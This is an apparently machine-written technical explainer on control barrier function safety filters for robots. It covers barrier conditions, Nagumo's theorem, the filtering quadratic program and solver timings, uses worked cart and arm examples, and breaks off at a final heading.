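# Control barrier function safety filters for robots

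## What a safety filter does and the mathematics it needs

A control barrier function safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and checks each command. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. The name comes from the barrier function, a function of the robot's situation that is positive inside the region where the robot should stay, zero on its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys uses on cars, quadrotors, walking robots and groups of mobile robots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) places such filters in the wider family of run time assurance, which also includes the system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive when its pilot loses consciousness.

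Safety filters are needed because some controllers, most clearly learned policies, perform well but have no proof of safety. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Its training does not guarantee that it will avoid collisions in a room unlike those in its training data. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eighteen such policies on simulated tabletop tasks. Fifteen completed more than 90% of the tasks on average, but broke at least one safety limit in 18 to 28% of their runs. Some of the limits are strict (pushing a nearby object by more than 5 mm counts), so a breach does not necessarily mean damage. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy π0.5 in simulated scenes with added obstacles. The policy completed 49.1% of its tasks, and only 23.1% of its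 runs were free of collisions. Adding a safety filter, without retraining the policy, raised the share of collision-free runs to 91.2% and task completion to 55.5%.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a deep neural network controller is often too complex to prove safe. A safety filter shifts the burden of proof to a much simpler component. The filter uses only the robot's state and the nominal command, which is the output of the ordinary controller, human operator or learned policy before filtering. The proof therefore still holds if someone retrains the policy or replaces it with a human operator. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter should supplement some prior confidence in the controller, not replace it.

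### One control cycle

The filter runs many times a second. In each cycle, sensors and estimation software supply the state, a list of numbers that describes where the robot is and how it is moving, and the controller sends its nominal command. The filter evaluates the barrier function at the measured state, works out which commands are acceptable there, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the acceptable command closest to the nominal one. The motors follow this command until the next cycle.

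In the hardware tests of Wilkinson and colleagues, the learned policy for a robot arm ran 10 times a second and each time returned a batch of 16 future actions, which the software joined into a continuous path. A map of the obstacles, built from laser scanners and cameras, updated 40 times a second. The filter ran 150 times a second, or about once every 6.7 milliseconds, and output a speed for each of the arm's seven joints. The difference in rates matters when people are nearby, because a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm between two runs of the policy but only 2.5 cm between two updates of the map.

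A control barrier function filter changes the controller's nominal command only as much as its constraints require, which may mean slightly reducing one joint's speed. An emergency stop, once tripped, replaces the controller's command with a fixed manoeuvre such as full braking.

### State, command and model

To check a command before the robot executes it, the filter needs a model that predicts the command's effect. Here x is the state and u is the command, which may be a set of speeds, accelerations or torques, depending on the robot. Motors have limits, so u must belong to a set U of permitted commands, usually given by a minimum and maximum value for each motor.

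Control barrier function filters mostly rely on a control-affine model:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The dot means rate of change over time. The term f(x), the drift, describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) describes how strongly each component of the command affects the rate of change of each component of the state. Both may be as complicated as the physics requires, but the command may enter only multiplied by g(x), not squared or inside a sine. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car on a race track using a model that fits this form. The car's state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The sines and cosines of the heading appear only in the drift, and the two commands, forward acceleration and angular acceleration, enter linearly. Ames and colleagues also require f and g to be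 locally Lipschitz, which limits how abruptly they can change between nearby states. If the control law is locally Lipschitz too, each starting state leads to exactly one motion.

A cart driving straight at a wall illustrates most of what follows. Let d be the gap to the wall in metres and v the speed of approach. The cart can drive at up to 5 m/s and brake at up to 2 m/s². The example has two versions, which differ in the command the motors accept.

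| | Speed-commanded cart | Acceleration-commanded cart |
|---|---|---|
| State | d | d and v |
| Command u | approach speed | acceleration towards the wall |
| Model | ḋ = −u | ḋ = −v, v̇ = u |
| Drift f | 0 | (−v, 0) |
| Command term g | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Limits | u at most 5 m/s | u at least −2 m/s², v at most 5 m/s |

In the speed-commanded version, the cart reaches any permitted speed as soon as it receives the command. In the acceleration-commanded version, the cart has momentum, so at 4 m/s it keeps closing the gap whatever the command is, and braking slows it only gradually.

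### The rate of change of a function along the motion

A filter has to predict whether the barrier function h is about to rise or fall. As the robot moves, each component of its state changes, and h changes with them. To get the overall rate, take each component in turn, multiply the slope of h in that component by the rate at which the component is changing, and add the results. The model splits those rates into a part that ignores the command and a part proportional to it, so the rate of h splits in the same way:

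ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

The first term, L_f h = ∇h · f, is the rate at which h changes through drift alone. The factor L_g h = ∇h · g is the additional rate that each unit of command contributes. (∇h is the list of slopes of h, one per component of the state, and mathematicians call the two quantities the Lie derivatives of h along f and g.)

For the speed-commanded cart with h = d, the slope is 1, the drift is zero and L_g h is −1. This gives ḣ = −u, so a commanded speed of 3 m/s shrinks the gap by 3 metres every second.

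An example in which both terms contribute to ḣ needs the acceleration-commanded cart. Let h be the gap minus the distance the cart would cover in one second at its present speed. With d in metres and v in metres per second, h = d − v. Its slopes are 1 in d and −1 in v, so L_f h = −v, L_g h = −1, and ḣ = −v − u. If the cart coasts at 3 m/s, h falls at 3 metres per second. Full braking, with u = −2, slows the fall to 1 metre per second.

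If h were still the plain gap d for this second cart, L_g h would be zero. The command would have no immediate effect on ḣ, because braking changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards. Barriers for such robots need an extra construction.

### Quadratic programs

The optimisation problem inside the filter is a quadratic program. In the standard form in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), with some letters changed to avoid a clash, the task is to choose a list of numbers z that will

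minimise ½zᵀQz + cᵀz subject to Gz ≤ k and Az = b.

The objective, which is the quantity to minimise, has no terms of higher order than squares and products of two unknowns. The constraints are linear, so each inequality rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the matrix Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that the objective never curves downward in any direction, the program is convex. Any permitted point with a lower objective than all nearby permitted points then has the lowest objective of all, so a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

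A safety filter chooses the command u that minimizes the squared distance ‖u − u_nom‖² from the nominal command u_nom, subject to the motor limits and the barrier condition. The squared distance expands to uᵀu − 2u_nomᵀu plus a constant, which has the required form with Q equal to twice the identity matrix and c equal to −2u_nom. The motor limits are already linear inequalities. The barrier condition sets a lower bound on ḣ that rises towards zero as the robot nears the edge of the safe region, and it is linear in u because ḣ is.

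The program's simple form depends on the control-affine model. If the command entered the model through a square or a sine, the constraint would be nonlinear in the command. The program also loses its simple form when designers work in discrete time and constrain the value of h at the next time step directly. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting problem is generally nonconvex.

Solvers for convex quadratic programs repeatedly solve systems of linear equations. An active-set method, for example, guesses which constraints hold with equality, finds the best point on those boundaries, and revises the guess until no improvement remains. This is fast for problems of the size found in robotics. *Real-Time QP Solvers* (2025), a review for legged robots, reports median solve times for whole-body control from 0.03 milliseconds with the solver DAQP to about 3 milliseconds with HiGHS. The arm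 filter of Wilkinson and colleagues places 679 sample points on the robot and the object in its gripper and imposes two constraints per point. In their timing test, solving the program with all 1,358 constraints took 1.35 milliseconds on average, less than the 4.75 milliseconds needed to calculate the barrier function from the obstacle map.

### States that are allowed and states that can stay allowed

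A fast solver is no help if the robot is already in a state from which no command can save it. The acceleration-commanded cart reaches such states easily. It must not run into the wall, so its allowed set, the states that meet this requirement now, contains every state with d ≥ 0. That includes the state in which the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. But stopping from speed v at 2 m/s² takes v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres, which is 4 m at this speed. Even if the cart brakes fully at once, it hits the wall about 0.27 seconds later at roughly 3.5 m/s.

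In robotics this is called an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, accounting for both the robot's motion and the obstacles'. For the cart, these states extend 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s and 6.25 m at the top speed of 5 m/s. This distance grows with the square of the speed, as the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* also illustrates.

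A filter needs a control invariant set. From every state in such a set, some permitted control law keeps the robot inside it for all future time. For the cart, the set contains the states with d ≥ v²/4 while the cart approaches the wall, and those with d ≥ 0 while it is at rest or backing away. If an approaching cart brakes fully for t seconds, the gap becomes d − vt + t² and the remaining stopping distance becomes (v − 2t)²/4 = v²/4 − vt + t². The difference between the two stays at d − v²/4, so a cart that starts with enough room to stop still has enough until it stands still. A command of zero then holds it in place.

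This is the largest control invariant set inside the allowed set, because every allowed state outside it leads to a collision. Hobbs and colleagues call it the viability kernel. Smaller control invariant sets are easy to find. For example, all states in which the cart stands still form one, but a filter that kept the cart in that set would never let it move. For robots with more complicated dynamics, there is seldom a formula for the largest set. Wang and colleagues computed it numerically for their race car and found that the safe part of the track shrank inward from the boundaries as the car's speed increased.

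The speed-commanded cart avoids the difficulty because a command of zero stops it instantly, so the whole allowed set is control invariant. The general rule, given in the textbook section, is that for a system without drift, the region of inevitable collision is no larger than the obstacle itself. No physical cart stops instantly, and the simpler model is accurate only to the extent that the low-level controller produces the commanded speed. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter outputs joint speeds, and their guarantee holds for the real arm provided the arm follows those speeds closely enough.

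The barrier function h determines which of these sets the filter keeps the system in. The safe set consists of the states where h is zero or more, and Wang and colleagues require it to lie inside the allowed set and be control invariant. With h = d, the safe set meets both requirements for the speed-commanded cart. For the acceleration-commanded cart it meets only the first, because it includes the state where the cart is at 1 m and moving at 4 m/s.

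## Forward invariance and the barrier condition

The filter needs a condition on the current values of h and ḣ that guarantees the state will stay inside the safe set at all later times, a property control theorists call forward invariance.

If a control law u = k(x) determines the command from the state, the robot follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)k(x). A set C is forward invariant for this system if every solution x(t) that starts in C stays in C for as long as the solution exists. Some solutions exist only for a finite time, such as those of ẋ = x², which grow without bound in finite time from any positive start. Forward invariance depends on the control law as well as the set. For the speed-commanded cart, the set d ≥ 0 is forward invariant under u = 0 but not under u = 1, which drives the cart into the wall from any distance.

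### Nagumo's theorem

Testing the definition directly would mean computing the motion from every state in the set. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a test that involves only the edge. Its modern version applies to a set of the form h(x) ≥ 0 and has two premises: the gradient ∇h is not zero anywhere on the edge, and each starting state leads to exactly one motion. Then

the set is forward invariant if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

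The theorem requires only that h not decrease at the edge of the set, because a state that moves continuously must cross the edge to leave. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains this geometrically with the tangent cone, which is roughly the directions in which a state can move without immediately leaving the set. The cone contains every direction at interior points, so it restricts motion only at the edge.

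If ḣ > 0 all along the edge, every motion there heads inwards, and the proof needs only that f is continuous. The case ḣ = 0, in which the state may slide along the edge, needs more care. Nagumo's paper (translated into English in Menner and Lavretsky, 2024, *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*) distinguishes two kinds of set. A set is admissible if at least one solution from each point stays inside for a while, and majorant if no solution leaves it. For example, the equation ẋ = −3x^(2/3), where x^(2/3) is the square of the cube root of x, has both x(t) = 0 and x(t) = −t³ as solutions from x = 0. The second solution leaves the set x ≥ 0, so the set is admissible but not majorant.

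A robot needs a majorant set. Nagumo proved that a closed admissible set is majorant if f satisfies a Lipschitz-type bound, meaning that f differs between a state outside the set and the nearest state inside it by at most a constant times the distance between them. The equation above does not satisfy this bound because the slope of x^(2/3) is infinite at zero.

### Extending the condition into the interior

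Nagumo's theorem makes a poor filter if applied literally, because it constrains the controller only at the edge of the safe set. With h = d, the speed-commanded cart has ḣ = −u, so it could drive at 5 m/s until the gap was zero and then have to stop instantly. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) point out in *Characterizing Safety* that a constraint active only on the edge can make the controller discontinuous and sensitive to model and sensor noise. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) note in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that a discontinuous controller may chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

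Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere removes the jump but is too strict. For the cart it means u ≤ 0, so a cart 10 m from the wall could never move to 9 m. More generally, h could never decrease, so once the robot entered a smaller set h ≥ c inside the safe set, it could not leave.

The barrier condition is a compromise:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The decay function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. h may fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but the permitted rate shrinks as the robot approaches the edge. On the edge, the condition reduces to Nagumo's ḣ ≥ 0. The simplest choice of α is the linear function α(h) = γh, where γ is the decay gain. With a gain of 1 per second, the cart's approach speed in metres per second may be at most its gap in metres. The table gives the highest approach speed each rule allows, given the cart's top speed of 5 m/s.

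| Gap | ḣ ≥ 0 on the edge only | ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere | ḣ ≥ −h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 0 | 5 m/s |
| 2 m | 5 m/s | 0 | 2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 5 m/s | 0 | 0.5 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Proof by comparison

For a linear decay function, a short calculation proves that the barrier condition keeps the state in the safe set. Suppose ḣ ≥ −γh holds throughout a motion, and consider the product e^(γt)h(t). By the product rule, its rate of change is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh). The bracket is never negative, so the product never drops below its starting value, which is h(0). Dividing by e^(γt) gives

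h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

The exponential is always positive. If h starts at zero or more, it therefore stays at zero or more.

This is called a comparison argument because it compares h with the solution of a simpler equation, ẇ = −γw with w(0) = h(0). The right-hand side is that solution, and h cannot fall below it. For a nonlinear decay function, the simpler equation is ẇ = −α(w). Although the robot may have dozens of state variables, the argument involves only one number, the value of h.

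Suppose the cart starts 10 m from the wall and its nominal command is always 5 m/s. With a gain of 1 per second, it covers the first 5 m at full speed in one second. From then on the condition binds, the speed in m/s equals the gap in metres, and the gap shrinks as 5e^(−(t−1)) without ever reaching zero. Four seconds after the start, the cart is 25 cm from the wall, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 10e^(−4) m, or 18 cm.

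### From Nagumo to control barrier functions

According to the survey by Ames and colleagues, Nagumo's result concerned equations without a controller and was rediscovered several times, including by Bony and Brezis around 1970. It reappeared in 2004 in the verification of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie proved safety with a function B whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every motion that begins in a given set of starting states. In the usual form, B is at most zero at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. If B never increases along a motion, no motion from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. The word "barrier" came from optimisation, where it means a term added to the objective function to keep the solution out of undesirable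 regions.

Barrier certificates were attractive because they avoided computing all the states a system can reach, which is often impractical for nonlinear systems. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

A barrier certificate verifies a system whose behaviour is already fixed. In 2007 Wieland and Allgöwer extended the idea to systems with a command and gave the first definition of a control barrier function. With h = −B, their condition requires some command to achieve ḣ ≥ 0, so it has the same drawback of not letting the cart approach the wall. Ames and colleagues note that viability theory, which studies whether some control can keep a state inside a set, had already produced the weaker condition ḣ ≥ −h.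 This is the barrier condition with a decay gain of 1.

The modern line began in 2014, when Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, designed a controller for a car that tries to hold a set speed behind another vehicle. The car had to keep a gap in metres of at least half its speed in kilometres per hour. They used what researchers now call a reciprocal barrier, a function B that grows without limit as the state nears the edge. Earlier work had required Ḃ ≤ 0, and they relaxed this to

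Ḃ ≤ c/B

for some positive constant c. Deep inside the set B is small and may grow quickly, whereas near the edge it is huge and may hardly grow at all.

One of their examples is the reciprocal barrier B = 1/h, for which Ḃ = −ḣ/h². Substituting this into their condition gives ḣ ≥ −ch³, which inside the safe set is an ordinary barrier condition with a cubic decay function. Solving the comparison equation gives h(t) ≥ 1/√(2ct + 1/h(0)²), a bound that also stays positive. With c = 1, a cart that starts 1 m from the wall is still at least 33 cm away after four seconds, whereas the linear condition with a gain of 1 only guarantees that it is at least 1.8 cm away.

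In their 2017 paper, Ames, Xu and colleagues discussed reciprocal barriers alongside zeroing barriers, which are functions h that equal zero on the edge of the safe set, and formulated the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) for the zeroing kind. They considered the unbounded values of reciprocal barriers undesirable in real-time and embedded software. For a cart 1 mm from the wall, B = 1/d is already 1,000, and the factor L_g B that multiplies the command is 1/d², or a million. B is undefined at the wall. A zeroing barrier stays finite on both sides of the edge, so the filter still has an inequality to enforce if noise pushes the state slightly out of the safe set. In their survey, Ames and colleagues accept that reciprocal barriers can suit some applications but prefer zeroing barriers because they remain well defined outside the set. Today "control barrier function" usually means the zeroing kind.

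### The theorem and its premises

For a robot with a command, the barrier condition becomes an inequality in u:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The function h is a control barrier function on a region D containing the safe set if, at every state in D, some permitted command satisfies this inequality. The central theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it, is that if h is a control barrier function and its gradient is not zero on the boundary of the safe set, then any Lipschitz continuous controller whose commands satisfy the inequality makes the safe set forward invariant. The theorem also assumes that the model describes the robot exactly and that the controller acts in continuous time.

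Finding a valid control barrier function is often the hardest requirement to meet. For the acceleration-commanded cart, h = d does not qualify, because no command can instantly stop a cart that is still moving when it reaches the wall. The function h = d − v also fails. At a gap of 3 m and a speed of 3 m/s, the cart is on the edge of the set h ≥ 0, where the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0, but h still falls at 1 metre per second under full braking. The cart could stop within 2.25 m, so the brakes are strong enough, but h = d − v is not a valid barrier function. *Designing Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls systematic design an open problem and lists attempts that use machine learning, searches over polynomials and expert demonstrations.

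The controller in the theorem is the complete law that drives the motors, including the filter. It must be Lipschitz continuous so that each starting state leads to exactly one motion, as Nagumo's theorem requires. Suppose the speed-commanded cart follows the law u = 3d^(2/3), with d in metres and u in metres per second. If h = d, the gradient is 1 and ḣ = 0 at the wall, so Nagumo's edge condition holds. But the gap obeys ḋ = −3d^(2/3), which has two solutions starting from d = 0, and one of them passes through the wall. The equation does not determine which one the cart will follow. A Lipschitz law prevents this ambiguity by ruling out the infinite slope at d = 0.

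Real robots satisfy the last two premises only approximately, because f and g never match the robot's dynamics exactly and a digital filter enforces the inequality only at the moments it runs.

### When the gradient vanishes on the edge

The 2017 paper did not state the gradient premise. Ames and colleagues acknowledge the omission in their survey and note that the proof relied on Nagumo's theorem, which requires the premise. Konda and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the 2017 paper's result can fail without it.

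The barrier condition can hold at every state in a safe set that is not forward invariant. Suppose the state is a single number x with ẋ = −1, and let h = x³, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. A state that starts at x = 1 reaches zero after one second and −1 after two, so the set is not forward invariant. The rate of change of h is ḣ = −3x² = −3h^(2/3). Let α(h) = 3h^(2/3) for h ≥ 0 and α(h) = −3|h|^(2/3) for h < 0. This function is continuous, strictly increasing, and zero at zero, as a decay function should be. With this α, the barrier condition holds with equality at every state in the safe set.

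The test fails because the slope of x³ is zero at x = 0. At that point ḣ is zero however fast the state is moving, so the condition ḣ ≥ 0 holds at any speed. If the example describes a cart approaching a wall at 1 m/s, x is the gap d between them. With h = d³ and this decay function, a filter would allow the cart to approach at up to 1 m/s at any positive gap. At the wall, L_g h is zero, so the inequality no longer depends on the command and the filter allows any speed.

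Replacing h = x³ with h = x exposes the error. The safe set is the same, but the slope is now 1, so ḣ = −1 at the edge, which violates the condition. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes a non-zero gradient at the edge in its definition of a control barrier function, which excludes h = x³.

Konda and colleagues instead require the inequality to hold on an open region that extends beyond the safe set. The counterexample violates this condition at x = −1, for instance, where h is −1 and ḣ must be at least 3 but is −3. The definition in the 2017 paper admits the counterexample because it lets D be as small as the safe set. The comparison proof by Konda and colleagues needs no assumption about the gradient and covers every solution even where several exist, so it applies to sets with corners and to sets as thin as a single point or a closed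 curve.

A linear decay function would also have revealed the problem. For positive x, the condition −3x² ≥ −γx³ holds only when x ≥ 3/γ, so it fails near the edge however large the gain γ is.

### Invariant sets without a decay function

The counterexample with h = x³ satisfies the inequality without being safe. The opposite also occurs: a set can be forward invariant although no decay function exists for its barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues give an example with two state variables,

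ẋ₁ = −½x₂ and ẋ₂ = 1 − x₁³,

and the barrier function h = x₂ − x₁². The safe set is the region on and above a parabola, and it extends without limit. Differentiating h and substituting the two equations gives ḣ = ẋ₂ − 2x₁ẋ₁ = 1 − x₁³ + x₁x₂, which simplifies to

ḣ = x₁h + 1.

On the edge, where h = 0, h increases at a rate of 1. The gradient is nowhere zero, so the set is forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem. Slightly inside the edge, at h = 0.01, h falls at a rate of 9 when x₁ = −1,000 and 9,999 when x₁ = −1,000,000. A decay function must set one finite limit on this rate for all states with the same h, and no finite limit is large enough here.

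Such examples need an unbounded set. Ames, Xu and colleagues prove that if the safe set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, and forward invariant, then a suitable decay function exists on it. They construct one by finding, for each r ≥ 0, the fastest rate at which h falls among states in the set with h between 0 and r. This rate is finite because a continuous function on a compact set attains its lowest value. It never decreases as r increases, because a larger r only adds states, and at r = 0 it is at most zero by Nagumo's theorem. Any strictly increasing function that starts at zero and is at least as large as these rates can serve as α.

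The survey by Ames and colleagues states the same converse for robots with a control input. If some control law makes a compact safe set forward invariant, and the gradient of h is non-zero on the set's boundary, then h is a control barrier function on that set. The barrier condition therefore doesn't rule out any such set that a control law can make invariant. A robot arm with limits on its joint angles and speeds has a bounded state, so its closed safe sets are compact.

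The converse guarantees that some decay function exists, but not necessarily a linear one with the designer's chosen gain. Ames, Xu and colleagues show that if the set is compact and ḣ is strictly positive everywhere on its boundary, a linear decay function with a sufficiently high gain always works. The designer's tuning of α then affects how cautiously the robot moves.

### Return from outside the set

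Noise or a disturbance can push a real robot out of the safe set. There, h and α(h) are both negative, so the barrier condition requires h to increase. If the speed-commanded cart must stay 0.5 m from the wall, then h = d − 0.5, and a bump that leaves the cart at 0.3 m makes h = −0.2. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ −0.2, so the cart must back away at 0.2 m/s or faster. The bound h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) still holds when h(0) is negative, so after three seconds the cart is at least 0.49 m from the wall.

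Ames, Xu and colleagues prove the general result with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every motion until the system settles. Their function is zero inside the safe set and −h outside it. If the barrier condition holds on an open region around the set, the function decreases whenever the state is outside the set. The set is then asymptotically stable, which means that nearby states stay near it and converge to it. The proof assumes that the set is compact or that solutions exist for all time. It covers only states where a permitted command satisfies the barrier condition, and it does not guarantee that they reach the set by any particular time.

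Forward invariance alone does not imply that a state outside the safe set will return to it. Konda and colleagues give the example ẋ = x with h = x. A state that starts at zero or above never becomes negative, so the set x ≥ 0 is forward invariant, but a state that starts slightly below zero moves away from the set. When x < 0, ḣ is negative, and no strictly increasing α with α(0) = 0 can satisfy the barrier condition. Requiring the condition outside the safe set as well is therefore stronger than requiring invariance, and it makes the robot recover from small excursions.

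## The quadratic program that changes the command least

With a single barrier and no command limits, the filter's program is

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Only u is unknown, and the factor ½ tidies the algebra without changing the answer.

This program has an explicit solution. Define

a = L_f h + L_g h·u_nom + α(h),

the margin by which the nominal command meets the barrier condition. If a is zero or more, the nominal command passes through. If a is negative, the filter must add a correction that raises ḣ by at least −a. A correction of a given length raises ḣ most when it points along L_g hᵀ, where each unit of length adds ‖L_g h‖. The shortest sufficient correction therefore points that way and has length −a/‖L_g h‖. Both cases fit into one formula:

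u = u_nom + (max(0, −a) / ‖L_g h‖²) L_g hᵀ

The survey by Ames and colleagues derives the same result from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints.

The barrier condition restricts commands to a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to L_g hᵀ. The formula projects an unsafe nominal command perpendicularly onto that boundary, leaving the component parallel to the boundary unchanged. If L_g h is zero, the condition does not depend on the command, so either every command satisfies it or none does. The definition of a control barrier function rules out the second case.

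For the speed-commanded cart with h = d and decay gain γ, L_f h is 0 and L_g h is −1, so a = γd − u_nom. When the request is too fast, the formula gives u_nom − (u_nom − γd) = γd. The filtered speed is thus

u = min(u_nom, γd).

With a gain of 1 per second and a gap of 2 m, the filter reduces a request for 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged.

The filter changes only the part of a command that lies along L_g h, as the example of a robot moving in a plane shows. The command is the robot's velocity, and a round obstacle of radius 1 m sits at the origin, so h = ‖p‖² − 1 for a robot at position p. At p = (−2, 0), h is 3 and L_g h is (−4, 0). The nominal command (2, 1) would make h fall at a rate of 8, but with a gain of 1 it may fall at no more than 3, so a = −5. The correction is 5/16 of (−4, 0), or (−1.25, 0), and the filtered command is (0.75, 1). The robot approaches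 the obstacle more slowly and keeps all of its sideways speed. If the nominal command is (2, 0), straight at the centre, the filtered command is (0.75, 0), which has no sideways component, and the robot can end in deadlock.

### Weights in the cost

The plain squared distance penalizes a one-unit change equally in every component of the command. A designer can replace it with ½(u − u_nom)ᵀW(u − u_nom), where W is a positive definite matrix, usually diagonal with one weight per component. The correction then points along W⁻¹L_g hᵀ, so components with larger weights change less.

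A straight two-joint arm lies parallel to a wall, with 0.8 m from shoulder to hand and 0.4 m from elbow to hand. Let h be the hand's distance from the wall. Turning the shoulder towards the wall at 1 rad/s reduces h at 0.8 m/s, and turning the elbow the same way reduces it at 0.4 m/s. The nominal command does both, so the hand would approach the wall at 1.2 m/s. When h is 0.4 m and the gain is 1 per second, the constraint limits the approach speed to 0.4 m/s.

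| Weight on shoulder : elbow | Shoulder speed | Elbow speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.20 rad/s | 0.60 rad/s |
| 4 : 1 | 0.50 rad/s | 0 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.06 rad/s | 0.88 rad/s |

With equal weights, the filter slows the shoulder more than the elbow, because the shoulder moves the hand more. If the shoulder's weight is four times as large, the shoulder keeps half its speed and the elbow stops. The hand approaches at 0.4 m/s in all three cases, because the weights affect which safe command the filter chooses but do not change the constraint. Weights also matter when a robot has both sliding and rotating joints. Without them, the cost adds squared metres per second to squared radians per second, so changing the units would change the robot's behaviour.

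For an arm with a task to perform, weights on single joints may be too crude. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, consider a seven-joint arm that must follow a path with its hand. The hand's position and orientation make up six numbers, so the arm can change its posture in one further way while the hand stays still. A filter that minimises the change in joint speeds pulls the hand off its path more than necessary when the path leads into an unsafe region. If the cost counts only the hand's motion, changes of posture are free and the arm makes needless movements. Morton and Pavone therefore minimise

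‖W_o J(q̇ − q̇_nom)‖² + ‖W_j N(q̇ − q̇_nom)‖².

Here q̇ is the list of joint speeds, J converts it into hand motion, and N extracts the part that leaves the hand still. Raising W_o protects the hand's path, and raising W_j protects the arm's posture. For torque-commanded arms, the method penalises changes in acceleration rather than torque, because the arm's inertia distorts the relation between torque and motion. The method was tested only in simulation, where setting both weights to the identity matrix worked well.

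### Several barriers at once

Each further barrier adds one linear inequality to the program, and a permitted command must satisfy all of them. As *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) states for speed-commanded arms, any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies every inequality keeps the robot in the intersection of all the safe sets. Barriers that are each valid on their own may still require incompatible commands, which makes the program infeasible.

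Correcting the command for one barrier after another does not solve the program. Suppose the planar robot is 1 m from each of two walls that meet at an angle of about 53°, and the gain is 1 per second. In suitable coordinates the two conditions are

u₁ ≤ 1 and −0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ ≤ 1.

The nominal command (3, 3) breaks only the condition for the right-hand wall. Projecting it onto the boundary of that condition gives (1, 3), which approaches the slanted wall at 1.8 m/s and breaks the condition for that wall. Projecting (1, 3) onto the boundary of the slanted wall's condition gives (1.48, 2.36), which again approaches the right-hand wall too fast. The quadratic program enforces both conditions at once and returns (1, 2), which meets both with equality.

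In general, the solution is the nominal command plus a non-negative multiple of L_g hᵀ for each barrier, and the multiple is zero for every constraint that does not bind. Once the solver has identified the binding constraints, it only has to solve a small system of linear equations.

A filter for a teleoperated humanoid robot uses this fact to save time. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used a Unitree G1 robot to work wall-mounted switches. The filter had to keep the robot's tool at least 5 cm from the neighbouring switch and the walls. It chose 14 joint speeds under 76 constraints. Forty-eight of these kept each of the tool's eight corners out of each of three forbidden boxes, at both the measured arm pose and the last commanded one. The other 28 were the joints' position and speed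 limits.

The control loop of Liu and colleagues runs nominally 50 times a second. If the nominal command satisfies all 76 constraints, the software uses it. If not, the software assumes that the same constraints bind as in the last accepted solution, solves the resulting small linear system, and checks the result against the KKT conditions. Only if both shortcuts fail does the software send the quadratic program to the solver DAQP, which runs in the background while the arm holds its last commanded position for that cycle. Before sending any command, the software also recalculates the barriers at the pose the command would produce, because the linear constraints use slopes from the present pose. If the full step fails this test, the software tries a half, a quarter and an eighth of the step.

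Liu and colleagues' constraint departs from the barrier condition when a corner of the tool is already too close to a box. It prevents the corner from moving closer but does not push it back out. A separate routine withdraws the arm if the operator keeps pushing.

### Solver speed

Published timings suggest that solving the program rarely limits the filter's speed. In a simulation study with 21 joints by Liu and colleagues, the longest solve took 0.747 milliseconds, while the slowest complete filter cycle took 14.59 milliseconds. In an arm simulation with 168 barriers, Morton and Pavone's controller averaged 3,210 cycles a second with speed commands and 1,890 with torque commands and the full dynamics. It sustained 1,000 cycles a second with more than 400 barriers under torque control. They ran an interior-point solver from Python on a small desktop computer. The 2017 paper by Ames and colleagues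 cited rates of 200 to 1,000 a second for related programs on a human-sized walking robot and scale cars.

Averages do not show whether the filter will meet every deadline. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) report a worst-case time of 28.04 microseconds for a filter on an electric motor drive with a control period of 150 microseconds. They used an explicit implementation, which works out the solution in advance as a set of formulas and only selects and evaluates the right one during operation. Such implementations suit small programs, because the number of formulas can grow quickly with the number of constraints.

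### A goal as a soft constraint

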